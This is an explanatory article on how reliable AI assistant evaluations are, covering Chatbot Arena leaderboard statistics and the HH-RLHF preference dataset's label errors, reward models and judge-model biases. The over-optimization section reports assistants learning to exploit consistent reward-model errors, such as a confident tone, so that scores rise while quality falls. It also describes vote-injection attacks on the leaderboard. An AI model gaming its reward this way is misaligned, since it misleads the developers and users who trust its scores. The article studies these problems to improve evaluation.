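Most developers compare their assistants with a few others, but Chatbot Arena lets the public compare hundreds. Researchers from several universities launched the site in May 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count, and the site computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

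Voters judge responses to their own prompts, which removes one weakness of paid ratings. But nobody checks whether they needed the answer or whether the answer was correct, and the voters are people who choose to spend time comparing chatbots.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two models are closely matched, the standard error of a score from $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. The 95% margin is about 22 points either way with 1,000 votes and about 12 with 3,000. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Their margins of error overlapped, so the difference is not suspicious, but a reader who looked only at the ranks would have thought one copy was clearly better.

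### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues complained mainly that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They asked anonymous models who had trained them, and identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google.

This inflates scores because the highest score usually owes something to luck. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of an assistant whose true score is 1,200. After 3,000 votes each, the standard error is about 6 points, so some copies score above 1,200 and others below by chance. If the company publishes only the highest score, it will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 10 points. With 50 copies, it will be too high by about 14 points on average.

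Singh and colleagues prove that this bias exists whenever there are at least two scores and they contain any chance error. Their estimates of its size are inconsistent. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20 versions. The simulated versions differ in real quality. For 50 identical versions, the appendix gives only about 18 points, using an approximation that somewhat overestimates the gain.

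Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation confused luck with real differences between versions, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

The operators have the stronger argument about the size of the effect. In the appendix's example, the true scores of 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the top scorer would on average score about 47 points above the typical version. About 43 of those points would reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and about 4 would be luck. Votes cast after the company chooses a version also reduce the error, because they played no part in the choice. If a score is 14 points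 too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will bring the expected error down to about 7.

But even if Arena's voters really do prefer a model, other people may not. Arena described Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). It said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version separately. A company that tests many versions can fit its model to Arena's voters better than a rival that submits only one. Willison also criticised an early reply from Arena for not addressing this incentive to test many versions, and pointed out that the unpublished scores would help people judge how good each company is at building useful models.

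Companies also receive prompts and votes from the site, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers trained a model with more Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain on the leaderboard itself. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

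The site has changed some of its rules since then. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a public score. If those votes came before the model's release, the score is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had nearly stopped showing 205 models while listing only 47 as retired. Companies may still test several private versions of a model and withdraw any of them before release, and Arena shares the results for unreleased versions only with the company. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

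### Rankings that a few votes can change

People can also manipulate open voting. Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 votes against equally good opponents. If someone adds 300 votes in its favour, its win rate rises to 54.5%, which adds about 32 points to its score. Anonymity is meant to prevent this, and Arena discards votes cast after a model reveals its name, but an attacker may be able to recognise a model from its responses. Huang and colleagues cite 2025 research by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred injected votes could change the top of the leaderboard. They also cite a study in which attackers identified models to vote for or against them.

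Rankings can be fragile even when everyone votes honestly. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first. Testing every set would take too long, so they used an approximation to find the most influential votes, removed them and recalculated the scores exactly. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model.

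If one model beats another by 5,001 votes to 5,000, removing two of the winner's votes reverses their order but changes the win rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Huang and colleagues chose the votes that would affect the ranking most, and losing two at random would rarely matter. Their result means that the top two models were practically tied, so rank alone was almost no reason to prefer the first. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert raters and carefully written prompts, were harder to overturn.

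Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which is the range from the best to the worst rank it could hold given every model's margin of error. A model ranked third might have a spread of first to seventh. Someone choosing an assistant could reasonably pick the cheapest of the models whose spreads overlap, or compare a few of them on their own prompts.

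## How HH-RLHF was made and how reliable its labels are

Scoring a model on HH-RLHF instead of collecting new votes means relying on the choices of a fairly small group of crowdworkers. The score's usefulness depends on how they worked and how often they picked the worse response.

### From a conversation to a stored pair

A crowdworker typed a request into a chat window for anything an assistant can do in text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision. They then saw two responses, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from different ones, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from there, with the crowdworker writing a follow-up and choosing between two more responses. A typical conversation contained about four of these choices.

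For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that people could push the model as far as possible toward harmful behavior. As a result, harmlessness conversations tend to get worse as they go on, while helpfulness conversations tend to get better. The published files mark the less harmful response as chosen, which means the chosen response is the one the crowdworker did not pick. Bai and colleagues came to think that this design made it harder to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, because the data rarely showed a good response to a harmful request. They advised others to have people pick the better response instead.

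Crowdworkers also indicated how strongly they preferred one response. Bai and colleagues left out ties and the weakest preferences, which probably removed many careless or arbitrary choices. They weighted the rest equally, so a narrow preference looks the same in the files as an overwhelming one.

Most of the crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They lived in the United States and held the site's "master" qualification. Bai and colleagues also tried its general and international workers, but spot checks suggested that their work was considerably worse. They then looked at the 20 or so people who had supplied about 80% of the data, and kept working with those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations. They guessed that people who write well also judge well. Reading a few conversations is much quicker than checking hundreds of choices,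 but it meant that nobody was selected for choosing accurately. Freelancers from Upwork contributed too, though Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the finished data. (The two 80% figures are a coincidence.)

### Three batches of responses

The helpfulness data came in three batches, and the responses improved from one to the next because the models did.

The base batch has about 44,000 comparisons. Its responses came from a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to respond as if its prompt included sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Anthropic had not yet trained the model on any of the crowdworkers' choices.

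The rejection-sampled batch has about 52,000 comparisons. The same kind of model usually wrote 16 candidate responses, and a reward model trained on the base batch selected which ones to show. The online batch has about 22,000 comparisons and came from assistants trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic replaced these assistants roughly every week for about five weeks, often running several at once.

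The three batches total about 118,000 comparisons. At four per conversation, they come from only around 30,000 conversations, and comparisons from the same conversation involve the same person and usually the same topic. The base batch also influenced the later ones. The reward model learned to give higher scores to the kinds of responses that crowdworkers preferred in the base batch, which made such responses more likely to appear in the next batch.

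Bai and colleagues thought the crowdworkers probably got better over the project. They also suspected that experienced workers drifted towards more esoteric requests, because the team had discouraged repetition. A difference between the base and online batches could therefore come from changes in the models, the workers or the requests.

### What the published files contain

HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. The three helpfulness batches and the 42,000 comparisons in the main harmlessness batch add up to about 160,000, so these counts seem to exclude the test pairs. The batches are in separate files, so a developer who only cares about helpfulness can leave out the harmlessness pairs. A single score on the whole dataset measures a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness.

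Each record contains the conversation twice, once ending with the chosen response and once with the rejected one. The two copies should be identical up to the last response, but they aren't always. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) left out 310 training pairs because the conversations didn't match. In such a pair, a model could tell the responses apart by what came before them.

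Bai and colleagues collected the data to train reward models, and they hoped releasing such datasets would become standard among researchers working on safe AI. They held back about 5% of the pairs they had at the time to check how well a reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices. They collected new comparisons from people to find out which of their finished assistants was more helpful.

Many other researchers have used HH-RLHF. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it. They read 100 of the citing papers that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant. Fewer than half were about safety. Most either used the dataset as a benchmark for methods of training on human preferences or cited it as background. A new training method that does well on this benchmark produces models that better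 satisfy these particular crowdworkers, but the improvement may not carry over to a developer's users.

Chehbouni and colleagues also analysed the topics of the conversations. The helpfulness pairs, which make up around 73% of the data and are longer on average, are typically about cooking, history and holidays, with "oregano" and "squash" among their most characteristic words. The harmlessness pairs are more about digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The only topic the two sets share is small talk between a person and an assistant, with words such as "help" and "want". The helpfulness pairs therefore test a model largely on what people on Mechanical Turk thought to ask a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. They are weak evidence of how well a model helps with programming or long research tasks, which today's assistants spend much of their time on.

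The best-known findings of Chehbouni and colleagues concern the harmlessness half. They read about 4,200 of its chosen responses and found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for a good reason or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a sensible answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. One researcher judged each conversation. These percentages don't apply to the helpfulness half, where people picked the better response and which the researchers didn't review this way. They do matter to developers who train on both halves. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, refused 0.1% of safe but alarming-sounding test prompts when trained on the helpfulness half, and 34% when trained on the whole dataset.

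### How often researchers agreed with crowdworkers

A label records which response in a pair was chosen. The 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers comes from about 320 of the held-back pairs. Bai and colleagues called this rate poor compared with similar projects such as InstructGPT.

If the researchers and crowdworkers were equally good at spotting the better response, the earlier formula for agreement rates implies that each was right about 75% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right only 63% of the time. So between about 25% and 37% of the labels would be wrong, even after Anthropic had removed the weakest preferences.

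This figure is only a rough guide. With 320 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. The sample came from the base and rejection-sampled data, including harmlessness pairs, so the figure doesn't measure helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was unusually bad, because their reward models did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Some disagreements must have been matters of taste, although a preference for responses with dead links clearly isn't.

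Noisy labels can still train a decent reward model. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on the set of researcher-written pairs that includes the election question. It picked the better response 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people in another company's study. Their largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This makes sense if many of the crowdworkers' errors were one-off slips, because a model that learns from thousands of choices mostly learns what they have in common.

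A test set doesn't benefit from this averaging. If the label on a test pair is wrong, a model that picks the better response loses a point, however many other labels are right.

### Checking the labels with other models

Paying people to re-judge 169,000 pairs would be expensive, so most later checks have used models. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 four times to choose the better response in each pair. They treated a label as confirmed if GPT-4 picked the response the human rater had chosen at least three times, and as reversed if it picked the other at least three times. They set aside pairs where GPT-4 split two to two and pairs with empty, identical or toxic responses.

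The table shows the results for the helpfulness test pairs, calculated from their counts, and how often Anthropic's final reward model agreed with the labels in each batch.

| Batch | Test pairs | GPT-4 confirmed the label | GPT-4 reversed the label | Anthropic's reward model agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,341 | 73% | 23% | 74% |
| Rejection-sampled | 2,746 | 64% | 30% | 70% |
| Online | 1,134 | 51% | 42% | 67% |

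Both models matched the labels less often as the responses improved. Bai and colleagues had expected something like this, because two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. This is a problem for testing current models, because the online batch has the best responses, so it is closest to what today's assistants write, but its labels look the least reliable.

The number of labels GPT-4 reversed doesn't measure how many were wrong, though, because it and the crowdworkers used different criteria. The crowdworkers had picked the more helpful and honest response, while GPT-4 was prompted to give helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight. The published prompt also puts the chosen response first and the rejected one second, so any position bias in GPT-4 would distort the result. Liu, Yi and colleagues hired three postgraduates to judge newly generated responses, but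 not to check GPT-4's relabelling.

They also trained two models, each once on the original data and once on a cleaned version, and scored their responses with a separate reward model. Training on the cleaned version raised the average score on helpfulness prompts by 0.3 points for one model and 0.4 for the other. If the usual formula for converting score differences into preference rates applies to that reward model, people would prefer the responses from the cleaned version roughly 57% to 60% of the time. But this is again a model's prediction of what people would prefer.

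Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found suspicious labels in HH-RLHF by using reward models trained on the dataset itself, rather than starting from an outside judge. They trained ten models and, for each training pair, averaged how much higher the models scored the chosen response than the rejected one. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average despite having been trained to do the opposite. This can only happen if the rest of the data supports preferring the rejected response.

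They also compared the labels with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 agreed with the label only 16% of the time where the ten models disagreed with it most strongly, and 96% of the time where they agreed with it most strongly. The average lead therefore predicts fairly well which labels GPT-4 would dispute. It also partly replaces the strength ratings that Anthropic left out. Reversing the labels with the lowest averages gave them a better reward model. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) similarly found that training against a reward model gave better results when the reward model had been trained on only the more reliable pairs instead of all of them.

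This method is good at finding labels that clash with the crowdworkers' usual preferences, but it can't find mistakes that most crowdworkers made, because all ten models would have learned the same mistakes.

### The 2026 audit of the test pairs

Errors in the test pairs affect every score computed from them. Song and colleagues at Google audited these pairs in July 2026. To avoid running an expensive model on every pair, they first looked for labels that were inconsistent with those of similar conversations.

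For each pair, the researchers found the 15 most similar conversations in the dataset. They had a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, predict which response the crowdworker had chosen, and recorded the probability it gave the actual label. They then had it predict again after showing it one of the similar pairs and its label. If the examples made the label seem much less likely, it probably contradicted how people had judged similar cases. If they made it seem much more likely, that was usually because the model had given the label a very low probability to begin with. The researchers flagged the 450 test pairs with the most extreme shifts in either direction.

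Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and judged whether either label was objectively wrong. It was instructed not to count toss-ups. It confirmed 191 errors. In one, a person who has been drinking asks whether they can drive and then insists that they're "finez". The chosen response suggests that they try driving first to see how it goes, while the rejected one advises against driving if they feel drunk and suggests a bus or an Uber.

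The audit examined only a small part of the test set, so the 191 errors it found, about 2% of all test pairs, don't measure the overall error rate. The comparison group of 450 randomly selected pairs gives a better estimate. Gemini found the label at fault in 18.4% of them, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. In the training data, it faulted the label in 14.9% of 1,490 random pairs. The errors there included invented history, fake web addresses, responses that broke off mid-sentence, and pointless clarifying questions that crowdworkers had preferred to a direct answer.

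Song and colleagues gave the same test pairs to two other judges, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Requiring at least two of the three judges to confirm an error left 118 errors, a 38% reduction, and requiring all three left 38, an 80% reduction. Gemini found a contradiction in 38% of the comparisons, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%, so the results differ partly because the judges have different thresholds for counting a label as wrong. If the random pairs followed the same pattern, the overall error rate would be about 11% by majority and 4% by unanimity. This is a rough calculation, but it shows how much the 18.4% figure depends on one judge.

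There is some evidence that the judges found real problems. Song and colleagues had three other models choose between the responses in the test pairs. The models' choices differed from the labels on about 37% of all pairs, 73% to 83% of the errors Gemini had confirmed, and 87% to 95% of those all three judges had confirmed. The comparison with all pairs is a little unfair, because the researchers had selected the flagged pairs for looking odd to a model. But on flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared, the models' choices differed from the labels 53% to 61% of the time, which is still less often than on the confirmed errors.

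The training data gave similar results. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on all of it, including the labels that Gemini had marked as wrong. After training, the model ranked the chosen response higher in 71% of a sample of clean pairs but in only 41% of the confirmed errors. It was trained on both kinds of label equally often, and it learned from the rest of the data to reject the wrong ones.

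The audit's main weakness is that it collected no new human judgments. The judges and the tested models learned from much of the same text and went through similar training, so they may share biases that people don't have, as the researchers acknowledge. Their judge also followed guidelines that put harmlessness above helpfulness, so it could have marked a crowdworker's choice as wrong even when the crowdworker had correctly picked the more helpful response. The audit also gives no separate error rate for the helpfulness half. Having several careful people judge each of a few hundred helpfulness pairs, with time to check facts, would settle more than using another judge model.

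### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, at random, and that a model picks the truly better response with probability $a$. The model matches a label if both are right or both are wrong, so its expected pair accuracy is

$$s = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$$

With 15% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 85%, and a model that is right 80% of the time scores 71%. Someone who knows the error rate $\varepsilon$ can calculate the true accuracy $a$ from the score $s$ using $a = (s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

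| Labels wrong at random | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 80% of the time | True accuracy behind a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 72% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% | 75% |
| 15% | 85% | 71% | 79% |
| 25% | 75% | 65% | 90% |

A score of 70% could therefore belong to a mediocre model or a very good one, depending on the error rate $\varepsilon$, which nobody has measured well. Label errors also shrink the measured gap between two models to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its true size. With 15% of labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points looks like 7, and detecting it takes about twice as many pairs. A developer who collects fresh ratings can pay for more pairs, but HH-RLHF is fixed at about 6,200 helpfulness test pairs, which gives a score of 70% a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way.

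Song and colleagues measured how much repairing the labels changes a model's score. Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the original data, scored 68.45% on the test pairs as published and 69.18% on the repaired ones. This gain of 0.73 points looks far too small. If 18.4% of the labels were wrong at random, a score of 68.45% would imply a true accuracy of about 79%, so repairing them all should add more than 10 points.

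But this small increase is no evidence that the labels are mostly correct, because the researchers repaired only the errors that Gemini had confirmed. Out of 8,535 usable pairs, they reversed 142 labels and dropped 49 pairs in which they considered both responses faulty. If 18.4% of all labels are wrong, there are about 1,570 errors, and the reversals fixed only 9% of them. The model had matched about 44 of the 142 labels before the repair and matched 98 afterwards. Those 54 additional matches account for 0.6 points of the increase. Dropping the 49 faulty pairs, which the model had got right about half the time, accounts for the other 0.1.

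Cleaning the training data had a similarly small effect. Reversing or removing about 3,900 of the 160,000 training pairs raised the model's score on the original test pairs from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one full training run per version. When training resumed from a shared point, with five runs per version, the average gain on the repaired test pairs was only 0.15 points.

The formula also implies that if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong at random, no model can match more than $1-\varepsilon$ of them. Anthropic's reward model matched 74% of the labels in the base batch, so at most about 26% of those can be random errors. The limits for the rejection-sampled and online batches are about 30% and 33%. All three are below 37%, the rate of random slips by crowdworkers under the most pessimistic reading of the researchers' agreement rate, so that reading is too pessimistic for the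 dataset as a whole.

GPT-4's verdicts on the online batch have the same limit. It disagreed with 45% of the labels on pairs where it reached a clear decision. If GPT-4 had been right and the crowdworkers' errors had been random, no model could have matched more than about 55% of those labels. Anthropic's reward model matched 67%, presumably on much the same pairs, so the crowdworkers must have been choosing on some fairly consistent basis that GPT-4 didn't share. That basis may have been a legitimate difference in taste or a mistake that many of them made.

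If the mistake was shared, the formula no longer applies, and the consequences are worse. Random errors shrink the gap between two models but leave the better one ahead on average. Suppose that in 10 of 100 pairs the crowdworkers all wrongly preferred a response with dead links. A model that always picks the better response would score 90%, while a model that picks the better response in every pair except those 10 would score 100%. The developer would then choose the worse model.

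## Scoring a new assistant with a fixed preference dataset

Every choice in HH-RLHF is between two responses that other models wrote. A new assistant's response to one of the stored prompts will almost never match either of them, so the dataset has no human rating for it. Developers instead test whether a model can tell the chosen response from the rejected one, score the new responses with a reward model trained on the stored choices, or have a judge model compare each new response with the stored chosen one.

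These methods can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Suppose someone asks, "I'm out of buttermilk. What can I use in pancakes?" The chosen response says to stir a tablespoon of lemon juice into a cup of milk and wait five minutes. The rejected one says to use plain milk. The new assistant writes a bulleted list with the lemon juice, thinned yogurt and thinned sour cream, and gives amounts for each. (This example and all its numbers below are fictional.)

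### Ranking the stored pairs

Pair accuracy requires only the stored pairs and a model that can give each response a score. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the pair accuracy over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the chosen response scores higher and 0 if it doesn't. A reward model outputs the score $r$ directly. If it gives the lemon juice response 1.4 and the plain milk response 0.3, it gets the pair right. It would also get the pair right with scores of 1.4 and 1.39.

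An assistant outputs text instead of scores, but it does assign a probability to every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to turn these probabilities into a reward. Their method, usually called DPO, trains the assistant directly on the stored pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It compares the assistant with a fixed copy from before this training, called the reference model. The assistant's implicit reward for a response is

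$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. The developer sets $\beta$, which controls how strongly training keeps the assistant close to the reference model. A response has a positive implicit reward if training made it more likely.

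The formula comes from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the assistant's drift from the reference model. An assistant that did this perfectly would give each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ gives the implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share that term, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

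Here is the calculation for the buttermilk pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and natural logarithms.

| | Chosen (lemon juice) | Rejected (plain milk) |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the reference model | −46 | −33 |
| Log probability under the new assistant | −40 | −31 |
| Change | +6 | +2 |
| Implicit reward | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The chosen response leads by 0.4, so the assistant gets this pair right. But the assistant is about 8,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, because their log probabilities differ by 9. Some of that difference is due to length, since each extra word in a response lowers the probability of writing that exact response.

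Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often an assistant gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, without using a reference model. A range of assistants trained on preferences, including Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common datasets, including HH-RLHF. Response length partly explains the low scores. On another dataset, four such assistants scored 40% to 42% on total probability and 53% to 54% after adjusting for length.

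DPO can also reduce its training error without changing which response is more likely. In the buttermilk example, the reference model gave the rejected response a log probability 13 higher than the chosen one. To reverse that order, the chosen response's lead in implicit reward would have to exceed $0.1 \times 13 = 1.3$. A lead of 0.4 reduces the training error on this pair from 0.69 to 0.51 but leaves the order unchanged. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF. When its error on unseen pairs was lowest, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

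Readers therefore need to know whether an assistant's pair accuracy uses implicit rewards or plain probabilities. The name of the measure can also be misleading. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) uses "win rate" for the share of HH-RLHF test prompts on which a model correctly distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. A 60% win rate in that sense means that the model identified the preferred response 60% of the time, not that its own responses won 60% of their comparisons.

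Chen and colleagues point out that a developer could get high pair accuracy by training a strong classifier on the pairs, but that the model might still write poor text. The calculation in the example did not use the assistant's bulleted list.

### Scoring new responses with a reward model

To evaluate the assistant's own text, a developer can take prompts from the dataset, have the assistant respond, and score the responses with a reward model trained on the stored choices. The developer compares each score with that of another response to the same prompt, such as the stored chosen one or an older assistant's. If the buttermilk list scores 0.9 and the lemon juice response scores 1.4, the predicted probability that a person would prefer the list is

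$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.9-1.4)}} \approx 38\%$$

Averaging these probabilities over all the prompts gives a predicted win rate. Averaging the scores first can give a different answer, because one very high score can outweigh several small losses. Suppose a new assistant leads by 4 on one prompt and trails by 1 on three others. Its average lead is 0.25, which would correspond to a win rate of 56%, but the average of the four predicted probabilities is 45%.

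These predictions are useful only if the reward model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people choose each response. For example, when one response scores 1 point higher than the other, people should choose it about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues checked this on the 35% of their data that they had held out from training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness choices were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness choices were slightly under-confident, so people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted.

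That check used responses much like the ones in the training data. A newer assistant's responses will usually be better, and Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell on pairs where both responses had high scores. They suggest that good responses may be harder to tell apart, that the training data contains fewer of them, and that two high-scoring responses will usually have similar scores. The last reason isn't really a fault, since a well-calibrated model should be less accurate when scores are close. But a developer comparing two good assistants will mostly have pairs with similar scores.

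Reward models can also strongly favour the worse response. This happened on three of Anthropic's researcher-written pairs, including the one with the polished but inaccurate account of US elections. In each pair, the assistant admitted ignorance in one response, but the reward model preferred the other, which sounded thorough but contained misleading information. If the new assistant often writes such answers, this method will overrate it.

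### Over-optimization

The problem gets worse when the assistant has learned from the reward model that scores it, or from a similar one. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will probably be too high, for the same reason that the best of many leaderboard scores is.

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection over a huge number of responses. Some of the reward model's errors are consistent, such as giving extra points for a confident tone, and the assistant can learn to write in whatever way earns those points every time. At first, the assistant's scores and quality both rise. Later, the scores keep rising while the quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization. The penalty for drifting from the starting point slows this down but doesn't remove the reward model's errors.

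Anthropic's split-half experiment showed this kind of inflation. Bai and colleagues ran versions of it with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. When they trained assistants against small reward models, the largest reward model eventually gave those assistants poor scores. A developer with several reward models should therefore evaluate with a large one that was not used to train the assistant, ideally one trained on different people's choices.

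Bai and colleagues saved versions of their final assistant at several points during training and used the reward model's scores to predict each version's Elo lead over the starting model. The predicted leads were much larger than those measured when crowdworkers compared the versions.

Much of the gap came from the prompts. To make the predictions, Bai and colleagues had each version write one response at the end of a conversation that other models had taken part in, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the versions from the first message. When they scored the responses from the crowdworkers' conversations instead, the predictions were considerably closer to the crowdworkers' choices, though still too high. Counting how often the reward model ranked each version's response higher, instead of averaging its scores, made no significant difference. The remaining gap probably reflects mistakes by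 the reward model.

Many HH-RLHF prompts are unfinished conversations with one of Anthropic's early models. A score on those prompts measures how well a new assistant continues a conversation that another model started, which users rarely ask it to do.

### Comparing new responses with the stored ones

In the third method, a judge model reads the prompt, the new response and the stored chosen response, then picks the better response. The score is the new assistant's win rate against the chosen responses. Nobody has to train a reward model, and the judge can be much newer than the dataset.

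Rafailov and colleagues used this method to test DPO on HH-RLHF. Their models responded to the single-exchange conversations in the test set, and GPT-4 compared each response with the chosen one. They started from Pythia 2.8B and, because no suitable reference model existed, made one by training Pythia to imitate the chosen responses. DPO was the only method they tried that beat the chosen responses without much extra computation per answer. Generating 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest worked about as well. They also tested a publicly available model that others had trained on HH-RLHF with reinforcement learning, but found no settings that made it better than the base Pythia model.

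Beating the chosen responses was a reasonable goal for a small model in 2023, but it is now a very easy one. A chosen response is only the better of two that Anthropic's models wrote in early 2022 or before, and because of label errors it is sometimes the worse one. Most current assistants should beat these responses nearly every time, so their win rates would all be close to 100% and would barely distinguish them. A developer can still use the HH-RLHF prompts, but it makes more sense to have the judge compare two current assistants' responses directly. This no longer really measures an assistant against the dataset, because it doesn't use the stored choices.

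Researchers still use the dataset with judge models. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives its instructions for HH-RLHF prompts in full. The judge has to favour the response that is more "helpful, relevant, accurate, clear, and harmless", write a one-sentence comparison, and then answer A or B. The resulting number measures overall quality and not just helpfulness, and the judge has no way to declare a tie. The paper reports a win-score instead of a win rate:

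$$\text{win-score} = 1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{total comparisons}}$$

The win-score is twice the win rate, with ties counted as half a win, so it ranges from 0 to 2. An assistant with 240 wins and 160 losses has a win rate of 60% and a win-score of 1.2.

### Position, length and other biases of judge models

Judge models often favour a response because of where it appears. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models in several languages, presented each pair of responses in both orders. When judging overall quality, the judges picked the same response both times in 70% of comparisons. In 16% they picked whichever response came first, and in 5% whichever came second. The bias towards the first response appeared in every language and for every quality tested.

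Other set-ups show a smaller effect. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five responses at once. Without bias, each position would hold the top-ranked response 20% of the time, and the actual figures ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. Developers can't assume that a result from one judge and format applies to another, but the check is easy to repeat.

The safest approach is to present every pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the preferred response changes. Choosing one order at random takes half as many judgments and favours neither assistant on average. But each assistant then wins about half of the comparisons that order decides, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If order decides 22% of comparisons, and an assistant wins 70% of the rest, its measured win rate will be about 66%.

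Length is harder to deal with because a longer response may really be more helpful. The best evidence comes from pairs that people considered equally good. When the *PRIMEAPE* judges picked a winner in these pairs, they chose the longer response 69% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* found that the longer response won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. This suggests at most a mild preference for length, although it doesn't show how often the longer response deserved to win. An assistant that usually writes more than Anthropic's early models did could benefit from such a bias on most HH-RLHF prompts.

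The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the result. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. People and GPT-4 compared summaries from three models with those from the same baseline, and GPT-4 judged them with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better captured the important information. The other also asked which was more concise, because GPT-4 had favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

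| Model compared with the baseline | Win rate with people | Win rate with GPT-4, simple prompt | Win rate with GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Trained to imitate human summaries | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning, very random output | 17% | 13% | 12% |

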